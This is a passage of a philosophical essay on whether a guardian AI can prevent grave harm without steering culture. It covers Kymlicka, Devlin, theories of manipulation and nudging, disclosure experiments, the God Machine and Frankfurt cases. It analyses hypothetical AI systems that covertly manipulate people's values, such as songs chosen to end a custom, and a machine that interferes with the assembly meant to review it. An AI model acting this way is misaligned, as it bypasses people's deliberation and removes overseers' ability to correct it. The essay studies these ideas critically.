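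In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On* (2016), Kymlicka restates a distinction from his 1989 book between the structure of a culture and its character, which includes the norms and customs of a particular time. People's interest in autonomy gives them a reason to protect the structure from outside threats, but it also requires them to let the character change as members make their own choices. In his original example, French-speaking Quebec changed greatly during the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, when people broke with much of the Catholic Church's authority, but the French-Canadian community survived.

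On this view, a guardian should stop invaders from scattering the islanders or banning their language, but should not intervene to save the dive. If the islanders give up the dive after arguing about it for ten years, they have changed the character of their own culture. The character also changes in case (d), but there the AI makes the choice.

Kymlicka admits that he never drew the distinction precisely, and that critics were right to ask how a court or government could apply it. He also accepts that people's interest in keeping their *own* culture may not hold over long periods in which cultures merge, or for very small cultures, which would include an island of a thousand people.

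It is also hard to see how structure alone could give anyone a meaningful choice. A girl on the island learns what courage is from particular songs and from an aunt who once made the dive, and these are part of the culture's character. If outsiders gradually replaced every song, story and norm, leaving only the island's name and language, the guardian might truthfully report that it had protected the structure, but few of the old islanders would value that protection.

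Kymlicka also agrees with the philosopher Charles Taylor that people become autonomous only in certain kinds of society and culture, so anyone who values autonomy should care about those conditions. This gives a guardian a possible reason to intervene if the islanders stop teaching their children to question anything. The guardian's aim would be to keep their choices open, but it would also be deciding what sort of upbringing counts as preparation for choice.

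### Devlin, Hart and the loss of shared morality

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, would have given the guardian a much larger task. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that England stop punishing men for consensual homosexual acts in private, arguing that some private morality is not the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965), that shared moral ideas hold a society together and that it may disintegrate if they weaken. He concluded that private immorality can threaten everyone, somewhat as treason does. He wanted the law to tolerate as much freedom as society could safely bear, but he thought no part of private life was in principle beyond its reach. He would have identified a society's morality by the considered judgment of an ordinary juror.

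If Devlin is right, the erosion of shared morality is a harm, and a guardian might have to prevent it by conserving whatever most people already approve of. On the island, where the shared morality honours the dive, the AI would have to protect the diving songs from their critics. A mother who campaigned against the dive after losing her son would count as a kind of subversive. In a village that had given up diving, the AI would have to suppress anyone who tried to bring it back.

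The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, including rules against violence, but saw no evidence that people who depart from conventional sexual morality in private endanger society. If Devlin instead meant that a society is identical with its morality at a given moment, then any moral change would destroy the society by definition, and "destruction" would mean only that people now think differently. Parliament largely accepted Wolfenden's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967, and society did not collapse in either country.

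Hart's reply fits well with Kymlicka's distinction, since a community can survive changes in many of its opinions. But it does not refute every claim about moral erosion. If new songs persuaded the islanders that rescuing a drowning stranger was foolish, people would drown. A guardian that asked who is likely to be hurt, how, and on what evidence could take that danger seriously while rejecting most of what Devlin wanted, but it would still have to decide what to do about the songs.

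### When the meaning of harm widens

The meaning of "harm" also changes. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam examined how psychologists had used the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice over several decades. He argued that each had expanded to include new kinds of cases and milder ones. For example, early research on bullying concerned children who repeatedly and deliberately attacked a weaker child. Later researchers also studied bullying among adults at work and online, and some relaxed the requirement that it be repeated or intended.

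Haslam thought a wider concept of harm can help people notice suffering they used to ignore, though it may also encourage them to see ordinary troubles as injuries. His evidence came mostly from academic psychology, so it does not show that every concept of harm will grow.

Even so, it is a warning against telling an AI to "prevent grave harm" without further instruction. If the AI follows the current usage of "harm", it might begin by preventing murder and be policing insults fifty years later, though nobody voted to change its mandate. If it keeps to its founders' usage, it will miss harms that people learn to recognise later. English courts did not clearly accept that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife until 1991, so an AI guardian built by an English government in 1900 might never have acted against such rapes.

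An AI that succeeds in preventing harm might speed up changes in what people consider seriously wrong. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of coloured dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Similar shifts occurred when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. These were short laboratory tasks, but they suggest that if an AI stopped all murders, people might begin to see the worst things they still did to one another as grave.

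Founders could list forbidden acts instead of using the word "harm", but the list would also need interpreting. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal pointed out that people who agree about preventing the "initiation of violence" soon disagree about whether trespassing or squatting counts. A list would at least let the founders require a public decision before the AI adds anything to it. The mandate could still grow, but somebody would have to propose and defend the change.

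### Propaganda as an attack

Another commenter imagined that the United States or China might tell a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. The commenter thought this could be extremely damaging and that the night watchman could prevent it. But the watchman would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. That task is more ambiguous than its other duties, and getting the line slightly wrong would be more likely to lock something in.

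The island example helps show why. Suppose a neighbouring island wants the harbour. Its AI sends over thousands of songs, all genuine and many good, which teach young islanders to despise their elders and distrust every council. Ten years later the islanders cannot agree on anything, including how to defend themselves. If the guardian waits for warships before acting, it may be too late to save much. If it blocks the songs, it is deciding what the islanders may hear, and they might have had good reason to distrust the council.

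Countries already influence one another through films, missionaries, radio stations and universities, and governments pay for some of this because they hope to change people's minds. A guardian that blocked all such influence would tend to preserve every culture as it was when the guardian arrived. But if it allowed all of it, the culture with the most persuasive AI could overwhelm the rest.

The guardian could instead forbid particular methods, such as forged documents, false identities and crowds of invented supporters. It could enforce these rules without deciding which ideas are good. But the rules would not stop the neighbour's songs, which are genuine, or an AI that openly floods people with arguments. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that sheer volume is a large part of what makes AI persuasive.

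A milder response would be to tell the islanders who sends the songs and why, much as the guardian tells a diver that the tide is out, and let them keep listening if they want. But the guardian would have to decide which campaigns deserve a warning, and a warning from the most powerful AI in the world would influence people too.

### Comparing the criteria

Five criteria might separate preventing harm from steering culture. To compare them, we can treat each one as a complete rule for when a guardian may act:

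- Aim: it may try to stop a harmful act, but may not try to change what people value, either for its own sake or as a way of preventing harm.
- Means: it may block or disarm people, but may not work on their beliefs or desires.
- Severity: it may act only when someone faces death or something comparably bad.
- Reversibility: it may act only if people can later undo the results.
- Consent: it may act only if the people in danger have not knowingly accepted the danger.

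The table applies them to seven cases. The fifth is the father who tells his son every night that a boy who will not dive is worthless.

| What the guardian does | Aim | Means | Severity | Reversibility | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the pusher | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disarms an invading army | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Talks a government out of invading | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
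| Stops a duel between informed adults | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Silences the father | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Blocks the neighbour's songs | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chooses songs that end the dive | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The severity of the harm does not distinguish the first case from the last, because people die in both. A severity test helps keep a guardian out of small matters, but it would let an AI redesign a whole culture to prevent one death.

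The criterion of means is the easiest to check, since inspectors can see whether an AI has access to the music service. But the night-watchman proposal includes a version of the ASI that relies on soft power, in case countries refuse to give it enough force to stop a major power. Oddly, the criterion would prevent this version from doing its job at all, while allowing one that destroyed missiles. An exception for openly reasoning with the person who is about to do harm would fix this without allowing the songs.

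It is hard to judge whether a change is reversible when it involves people's tastes. If Britain legalised duelling, hardly anyone would want to fight. That might be because the custom is beyond recovery or because people are glad to be rid of it, and an observer could not tell which.

Consent separates the duel from the invasion, though less cleanly than the table implies. Civilians have not agreed to an invasion, but two volunteer armies might agree to fight on an empty plain, and under the criterion the guardian would then have to let them. An officer in 1840 who accepted a challenge because refusing would ruin him had only weakly consented. Feinberg held that coercion makes a choice less voluntary, but it is unclear whether a regiment's scorn for an officer who refuses counts as coercion. If it does, much of the island's diving may also be involuntary, because the village sings about those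 who jump, and presumably not about those who back out.

Aim is the criterion that best explains the difference between the pusher and the songs, but it is also the hardest to verify, so a cautious design would combine it with others. For example, the guardian could act only when aim, severity and consent all allow it, and the islanders could keep running the music service themselves in case the guardian's builders were wrong about its aims. This guardian would stop the pusher and the army. It could talk a government out of invading, and it would leave the dive alone. It would also let duellists fight if they had really consented. People who think a guardian should prevent self-inflicted harm would reject that result.

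The cases of the father and the neighbour's songs remain undecided. When the AI stops the pusher, it can describe the injury, a person falling to their death, without mentioning what anyone values. The father's son may never be physically injured. He is harmed by coming to believe that he is worthless unless he dives, so the AI cannot protect him without trying to affect what he believes. It faces the same difficulty when the islanders learn from the neighbour's songs to despise one another.

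## Whether influence is wrong because it is hidden

If the AI announced that it was choosing songs to end the dive, many people would object less. This suggests that soft control is wrong mainly because it is hidden, and that an AI could fix the problem by being open about it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defends a strong version of this idea. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily discover by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Someone who hears an argument can weigh it, and someone with a gun to her head at least knows why she is handing over her money. A manipulated person cannot take the influence into account, so she may act for somebody else's reasons while thinking they are her own.

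Suppose a shopping app detects that a man spends most when he is lonely, so it sends him offers on Sunday evenings, when he usually feels that way. He sees the offers but doesn't know why they come then. A shopkeeper could do the same to a few customers she knew well, but the app can do it to all its users.

Yeung (2016) coined the word in her title, *‘Hypernudge’*, for nudges that adapt to people in this way. She compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from her new position and the traffic. A hypernudge keeps changing in response to what the user does and to trends among other users. It sends data back to its designer, who can use the data for other purposes. A hump also affects only one or two cars at a time, while Facebook can affect millions of people with one change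 to the program that ranks their posts. When Yeung wrote, the average user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300, and Facebook typically changed the ranking two or three times a week.

### What can be hidden

A person may not know that an influence exists, how it works, or what it is for. These kinds of ignorance do not matter equally. Smokers know that the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are meant to put them off smoking, though few could explain the psychology. Sunstein has asked whether the government would have to explain the psychology to avoid manipulating them. If it would, almost all influence would be manipulation, since people seldom know exactly why something influences them.

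A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that smokers understand that the government is using the pictures to disgust them into quitting. But suppose it emerged that alcohol companies had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead. Smokers would have seen the same pictures and been just as aware of them, yet they would rightly feel used.

The purpose also matters when some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man on a packed subway train who cannot help bumping into people. To get ahead of a rival for a job, he bumps the rival out onto the platform just as the door closes. Having to bump into somebody does not excuse this. Similarly, a music service has to put some songs first, but that does not excuse every reason for choosing them.

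People on the island know that the service ranks songs, and some may know roughly how, but they do not know that its purpose is to end the dive. A notice that "an algorithm selects your music" would be true but would omit that purpose, which is what they most need to know.

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence with a hidden purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Belohrad, who says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The entry objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone and boys who press a friend to smoke hide nothing, though people commonly call both kinds of pressure manipulation.

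### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk (2021) collects further examples in *(Online) manipulation*. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. An online marketing expert starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly how and why the advertisers chose her, but she still begins to have doubts.

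Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the view that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a car salesman flatters a buyer's pride to sell him a more expensive model. On this view, the salesman hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through the flattery, so whether he manipulates depends on how alert the buyer is. Klenk fears that policymakers would conclude that the public needs training in spotting tricks, when they should be restraining the people who play them. Defenders could reply that a failed attempt to manipulate is wrong too, which seems fair. But that reply doesn't cover the father and the advertisers, who aren't trying to hide their influence.

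Robert Noggle's account of manipulation does not depend on secrecy. In a 1996 paper he argued that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should be on what matters to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, and the father is manipulative if he produces more guilt than the trip deserves. The account explains what lying and guilt trips have in common, but it has trouble with nagging, which can wear a person down without giving her any faulty belief or feeling.

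Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred because it judges an act by what the influencer is trying to do. On this account, surprisingly, the island's AI might not be manipulating anyone if it sincerely thinks the dive is foolish, because it believes that it is improving people's attitudes, as a teacher does. Other philosophers say that influence is manipulative only if the attitude it produces really is faulty, in which case we have to know whether the dive is worth the risk before we can say whether the AI manipulated the divers. The ideal for attention may avoid this problem, because even an AI that is right about diving would have to admit that listeners who never hear why anyone dived are missing something relevant.

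In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) proposes that manipulation is influence that does not respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This covers the baby advertisements and probably the songs, since people do not usually deliberate about a tune. But it may also cover innocent influence, such as the grandparents' songs. The Stanford entry gives similar examples, such as dressing up for an interview, which gives the employer little evidence of what the applicant is like on an ordinary day. Sunstein's earlier definition depended on whether an influence "sufficiently" engages reflection, but it leaves open the moral question of how much is sufficient.

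Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person manipulates someone if she tries to make him do, think or feel something without caring whether her method shows him any reasons for it. Parents often influence small children like this, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible. His account gives the clearest answer about the songs. The AI is manipulating people if it promotes whatever makes them lose interest in diving fastest, even if it announces the plan. Promoting a ballad about a drowned boy because it shows the harm the dive can do is not manipulation, though doing so in secret may still be wrong.

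### Types, instances and the publicity test

The philosopher Luc Bovens noticed that openness can apply to a type of influence or to each instance of it. A government might announce that it sometimes places subliminal images in films, which would make it open about the type, but a viewer still could not tell when she was being shown one. Bovens thought this was not enough. He asked that a watchful person be able in principle to spot each instance, though he did not want a label on every nudge, because many nudges, in his phrase, "work best in the dark". Fruit placed at eye level meets his standard, because anyone who wonders about the layout can look at the shelf, but a subliminal image does not.

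Hypernudges fit this standard badly. A user who looks carefully at her screen sees one arrangement of posts, but not the arrangements other people got or the one she would have got yesterday. There may be nothing there that a watchful person could notice.

Yeung considers telling people about the influence in advance. A cafeteria might put up a sign saying that it displays healthier dishes more prominently because many customers want to eat healthily but find it difficult. She thinks this could remove the objection, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, though it might also weaken the nudge. She then imagines Facebook telling users that its ranking serves its commercial success. That would not excuse tilting an election, because users would not know that this was happening. A notice that the ranking favours particular candidates would be much better, since people who kept using the site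 could be said to accept it. But hardly anyone reads such notices. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year.

Thaler and Sunstein rely on Rawls's publicity test, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. This rules out bribed officials and rigged news feeds. But officials can apply the test privately, conclude that they could defend the policy, and never tell anyone about it. An AI that was very confident in its own arguments would nearly always conclude that it had passed. The test is much more useful if whoever applies it must actually defend the policy to people who can reject it.

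A person who cannot spot a nudge may still be able to resist it. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that how transparent a nudge is has at best a weak connection to how easily people can resist it. Someone who hates fruit will walk past it whether or not she knows it was put at eye level to encourage her to take it. Whether people who do know about a nudge can resist it is a question for experiments.

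### Experiments on disclosure

Much of the evidence concerns defaults. Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked 132 seriously ill patients to fill in forms stating what care they wanted near the end of their lives. When care aimed at comfort was already ticked, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 61 per cent when nothing was ticked and 43 per cent when care aimed at prolonging life was ticked.

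In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) tested disclosure with a hypothetical version of such a form. They told some people about the default before the choice and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested whether a nudge still works when it is not hidden. In a laboratory, participants decided how much money to give toward cutting carbon emissions, and suggesting an amount raised their gifts. Telling some participants that the suggestion might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly change its effect.

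*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel and colleagues, 2016) reports seven experiments in which disclosing a default changed how fair people thought it was without making it less influential. People may accept a disclosed default because they agree with its purpose, but the experiments gave evidence of a more troubling explanation, that people did not know how to correct for the default because they still thought mainly of reasons in favour of it. Asking them to put into words what they liked about each option, which is closer to Koralus's tutor than to a warning label, did reduce the effect.

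These results come mostly from low-stakes online studies, and very few tested a real nudge outside the laboratory. Publication bias may also have affected them, as it did the wider research on nudges. The results show that some nudges can still work when disclosed, but not that all will.

The results for AI are similar so far. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far readers changed their minds, how accurate they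 thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

A label of this kind identifies the author but doesn't warn of bias, so perhaps readers had no reason to discount the message. In their work on slanted writing assistants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote with it. The participants' attitudes shifted just as they had without a warning.

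All of these experiments were short. People who see the same trick every week may learn to discount it, as many have with advertising. Nobody has yet tested whether a year of honest labels would make people harder to sway or whether people would stop reading the labels.

### A harmless secret and an irresistible argument

Hidden influence is sometimes innocent. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation and whose influence the patient never notices. Or suppose the AI has the cliff path resurfaced so that walkers drift a few feet away from a crumbling edge. Nobody notices, and if the AI told the walkers, they would have nothing to reconsider and hardly any would mind. The songs are different because the AI hides something that would matter to the islanders' own decisions. A diver who learned of the plan might reconsider why she had lost interest. Hiding influence therefore seems to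 do harm by depriving people of information they would have used in deciding.

Suppose an AI hides nothing. It tells the islanders that it wants to end the dive, publishes its methods, and invites anyone interested to talk to it. Nine out of ten who accept give up diving, and knowing its aim makes no difference. This is somewhat realistic, since the AI systems that out-argued expert debaters were also openly trying to persuade people.

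Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that the AI coerced the islanders if they could not resist, and merely persuaded them, perhaps with bad reasons, if they could have resisted but did not. Either way, the defenders say, the islanders knew what was happening and made the decision themselves. This answer seems to excuse the AI too easily, because being able to resist means very little when almost nobody does. On the other hand, the AI may have succeeded because its arguments were good, and it would be strange to call an argument manipulative because it convinced people.

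One test is whether the AI could also have talked the same people into diving. The writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested moved opinion in whichever direction the researchers chose. If the AI could have persuaded the islanders either way, their change of heart is evidence of its skill and only weak evidence about the dive. They could protect themselves by hearing an equally skilled AI argue for the dive before deciding. That would help them more than another notice, though they would first have to know that they needed to hear the other side.

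Openness does let the islanders respond to what the AI is doing. They can argue about it in the council, demand its records, take the music service away from it, refuse to talk to it, or blame whoever gave it the task. A republican like Pettit cares most about these powers, and no one can use them against a plan she has never heard of. Openness may also lead the people in charge to avoid aims they would be ashamed to announce. But these powers belong mainly to people acting together, and a diver alone with a very persuasive AI gets little protection from knowing that it is persuasive.

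### Proposals for marking and governing influence

A useful mark on a nudge would have to identify who was responsible for it, what it was for and roughly how it worked. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) goes further in a design for AI assistants used through headsets or glasses. Hidden influence is a particular worry with such devices because they can change what a person sees as well as what she reads. The design requires an assistant to be transparent, to adapt its help so that users get better at deciding for themselves, and to let them refuse, dispute or reverse what it does. In one example, a calendar highlights the weeks a person has set aside for rest and asks her to confirm before she books over them, so she can see the influence and override it. Piumsomboon intends the three requirements to guard against trickery, the bypassing of deliberation, and pressure. The requirements are so far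 a blueprint, and how well they would work is unknown. He also concedes that choosing what to make visible is not neutral.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses "stealth influence" for cases in which a chatbot that acts like a friend shapes a person's decisions without her awareness. Every reply may be warm and sensible, but after months of steady agreement she may come to believe that anyone who disagrees with her does not care about her. Someone checking the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Banning sympathetic phrases would not help either, because a colder system that was always available could do the same harm.

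Xu and colleagues also reject special rules based only on a list of vulnerable groups. Someone who was not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March, after a divorce. They want the system to respond to the situation, including the user's state, what she is discussing, how her relationship with the system is developing, and features such as permanent memory. The warning signs for stealth influence include handing over important choices and repeatedly asking for confirmation. The judgement that someone is vulnerable should end when the situation does, so that nobody is permanently labelled.

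This approach has a better unit of concern than labelling each message does. But it requires the system to watch its users closely and to detect a dependence that it may be causing. It is also designed for individuals who show signs of trouble, and the islanders would show none.

### Openness about a slow change

*Behind the Paper*, a post about a paper on AI and choice, suggests that transparency may not be enough when influence builds up "one recommendation at a time". In the island example, suppose an islander hears 20 songs a day and one in ten is about diving, which comes to 730 diving songs a year. If the AI reduces the proportion from 10 per cent to 9, she hears 657. No song she hears has been altered, and most of the influence lies in the 73 she did not hear, which the service cannot label because it never plays them.

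Bovens wanted people to be able to spot each instance of influence, which is therefore impossible here even for the most watchful listener. The islanders would instead need totals, such as the counts of plays and requests an auditor would compare, and a list of what the service had stopped recommending. The service could also keep a few hundred volunteers on the old ranking, so everyone could see how the volunteers' tastes diverged from those of other listeners. The volunteers would still talk to their neighbours, which would blur the comparison, but a large difference would still be easy to see.

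To make the purpose public as well, the service's operator would have to announce in year one that the service was meant to end the dive, and defend that plan to islanders who still admired divers. Passing the publicity test at the start would not settle the matter for thirty years, because children born later would not have heard the debate. The council could vote on the plan again every few years, but each time more of the voters would have grown up with the AI's songs.

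The islanders could partly correct for this by recording the first debate in full, including the strongest argument for the dive, and by playing the old songs before each vote.

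## Whether choices still matter when an AI would stop the worst ones

Even if a guardian AI worked openly, left culture alone and stopped only the gravest harms, some people would feel that it had taken something from them. If nobody can commit murder, perhaps nobody deserves credit for not committing one. Philosophers have debated this using an imaginary computer called the God Machine.

### The God Machine

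Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson described the machine in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), during a debate about using drugs and other biomedical treatments to make people morally better. They took the idea seriously because, as they argued in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), people now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and moral education probably cannot ensure that nobody uses those means.

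The God Machine monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It does not prevent petty theft or other small wrongs. But if someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. On the island, a man might come up behind a rival at the edge of the cliff, feel a moment's hatred, and then start thinking about something else, unaware that the machine had intervened.

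Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that people would keep most of their freedom under the machine. Laws already restrict what people may do, and nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves because of it. They admit that the machine goes further than laws, which people can break if they risk the punishment, because it makes the crime impossible. They think the crimes are horrible enough to justify this. They also think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so the machine should do it only to prevent something worse, which is why it lets small wrongs pass.

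### Harris and the freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris finds the machine horrific. His objection builds on his earlier paper *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), which quotes God in Milton's *Paradise Lost* saying that he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that God could have made people unable to do wrong only by taking away their freedom. He thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Without that gap, people no longer choose to be good, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Harris still supports moral improvement by old methods, such as teaching children to imagine themselves in other people's place, because these leave people able to choose badly.

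Harris also objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion. They quote Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who has heard about parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". This is a strong reply, because the person who learns from a wrong is usually not the person harmed by it.

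The disagreement is partly about how much freedom is worth. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes DeGrazia's warning against exaggerating freedom's value, since moral behaviour also matters, regardless of how free it is. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that an Aristotelian reading of Harris's objection may help it withstand the God Machine example. But Harris's defenders would still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good behaviour people would gain by losing it.

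Harris also asked who could review or challenge the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it and settle borderline cases. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the forbidden list permanently, and the machine would interfere with the assembly's decision if members were about to remove one. This protects the list, but it also means that the machine would control the people who are supposed to control it. Sparrow argues against friendly AI on the grounds of domination, and he had made the same kind of argument against the machine in *Better Living Through Chemistry*. He thinks the machine takes away people's freedom altogether, even when it does nothing, because a machine that can remove a murderous intention could remove any other.

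### Stopping the act and leaving the mind alone

A guardian AI could instead hold the arm of the man on the cliff, or catch his rival on the way down, and leave the man's mind as it was.

"Freedom to fall" can mean the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose to do wrong. The God Machine takes away both, but the guardian takes away only the freedom to do wrong. A man stopped by the guardian has still decided to kill someone. He and his neighbours know this, so they can put him on trial, and he can feel ashamed or try to become a different person. Under the God Machine, he goes home believing he is decent. The machine might change his mind every week for years without his learning that he has anything to be ashamed of.

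Sparrow points out that sedative gas can stop an assault, but that hardly anyone would say it had made the attacker a better person. He is criticising people who call any improvement in behaviour moral enhancement. The example also fits a guardian's job quite well, because a guardian doesn't need to make the attacker a better person.

Sparrow distinguishes moral education from biological manipulation in a similar way. A teacher should be able to justify what she teaches, and she speaks to the pupil as someone who may answer back. Anyone who alters a brain, as the God Machine does, only has to make the alteration work. A guardian that tells the man to step back, and grabs him only if he doesn't, at least leaves him able to argue about it afterwards.

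This restraint makes the guardian less effective. The rival on the cliff suffers a terrible fright that the God Machine would have prevented. Some attacks also can't safely be left until the last moment. Once someone has released an engineered virus, it may be too late to stop the deaths, so the guardian has to act during the preparations, which may have an innocent explanation. A machine that read minds would make fewer mistakes at that stage, but everyone would have to let it read theirs. Persson and Savulescu defend this by observing that believers don't accuse an all-knowing God of violating their privacy, and they suggest that perhaps there is no right to privacy.

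### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Most people never try to kill anyone, so the question that matters to them is whether their good behaviour is still their own when they could not have behaved otherwise. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) gives the best-known argument that it can be. It rejects what Frankfurt calls the principle of alternate possibilities, under which a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have acted differently.

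Frankfurt starts with threats. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his reasons and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even if he would have given in to it had he not already decided.

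An opponent could say that this Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will make him decide as Black wishes, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain.
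3. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.
4. Jones could not have done otherwise. But Black's readiness to act had no influence on what he did, so he is as responsible as if Black had not been there.

In a footnote, Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place, and Persson and Savulescu developed the God Machine from an example of this kind. If Frankfurt is right, Harris's remark about virtue confuses doing what you have to do with doing it because you have to. Suppose a woman thinks of pushing her rival off the cliff, remembers the rival's children and walks home. An AI would have stopped her anyway, but she walked home because of the children, so she deserves the same credit as if no AI had been watching.

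Frankfurt's argument preserves a person's responsibility only while the intervener stays idle. If the God Machine redirects a would-be murderer's thoughts, he deserves no credit for not killing. A guardian can also influence people without intervening, if they know it exists. A man may leave his rival alone only because he knows an attack would fail. Frankfurt proposes that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. By that standard this man deserves no praise, though the same is true of a man who holds back only because he fears the police.

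### What Frankfurt's cases leave open

Frankfurt's argument depends on Jones having no alternatives. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accordingly treats the cases as ones in which a person is responsible without having control. People who live under a guardian could likewise be responsible for everything they do and still have lost some control.

Harris (2016) thinks that people can lose a freedom even if they never try to use it, and *Moral Blindness* gives two examples. One is a man who is proud of his passport and likes knowing that he could leave, but the authorities have secretly cancelled it. He never tries to travel, so he never finds out. The other is a seriously ill woman who keeps a store of painkillers in case she wants to end her life. A God Machine secretly replaces them with sugar pills, and she dies naturally without ever trying to take them.

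Persson and Savulescu would probably say that the man stayed at home freely, since they hold that someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that it is locked does so freely. Both sides can be right, because the man is responsible for staying but is also less free than he believes. Their underlying disagreement may be about whether the missing option was worth having. The freedom to travel is valuable, and many people value control over their own death, but Persson and Savulescu deny that a right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities. Harris's painkiller example is still a useful warning of what a machine might do if its definition of a grave wrong included harm to oneself.

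People under a guardian can also still decide to push someone and begin to do it, because the guardian controls only whether certain acts succeed. Jones lacks this ability because Black controls what he decides.

The main objection to Frankfurt is what the course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests a twitch that has always crossed Jones's face before he makes a particular choice. But then Jones could have given a different sign, so he had a small alternative after all, and the example doesn't refute the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

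A defender of Frankfurt can answer that an involuntary twitch is too slight to make anyone responsible. Critics then ask how reliable the twitch is. If it guarantees the decision, the example seems to assume that earlier events determine what people choose, and many who accept the principle think that nobody would be responsible if that were true. Otherwise, Jones could still change his mind after the twitch, when Black has stopped worrying. Frankfurt partly anticipates this objection in his footnote, where he says that the twitch must have some causal connection with the decision, but that earlier events need not have determined the twitch.

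Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's argument. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) names David Widerker and Robert Kane among those who think his original example is fundamentally flawed, and offers a new one meant to escape their objections. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility and determinism are compatible, but calls his way of defending it bad.

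Even if Frankfurt is wrong and responsibility does require an alternative, people under a guardian can still be responsible, because it leaves them a much larger alternative than the twitch that would alert Frankfurt's intervener. Responsibility is harder to defend under the God Machine. When it acts just after a decision to murder, the person has briefly made that choice before he forgets it, but when it acts beforehand, he is left with only a sign like the twitch.

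### Free to optimize

People also want their choices to affect what happens. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) examines this with an example in which an AI predicts that a woman will make $999,750 if it leaves her alone. To bring her to at least $1,000,000, the AI gives her $250, and she earns the rest as predicted.

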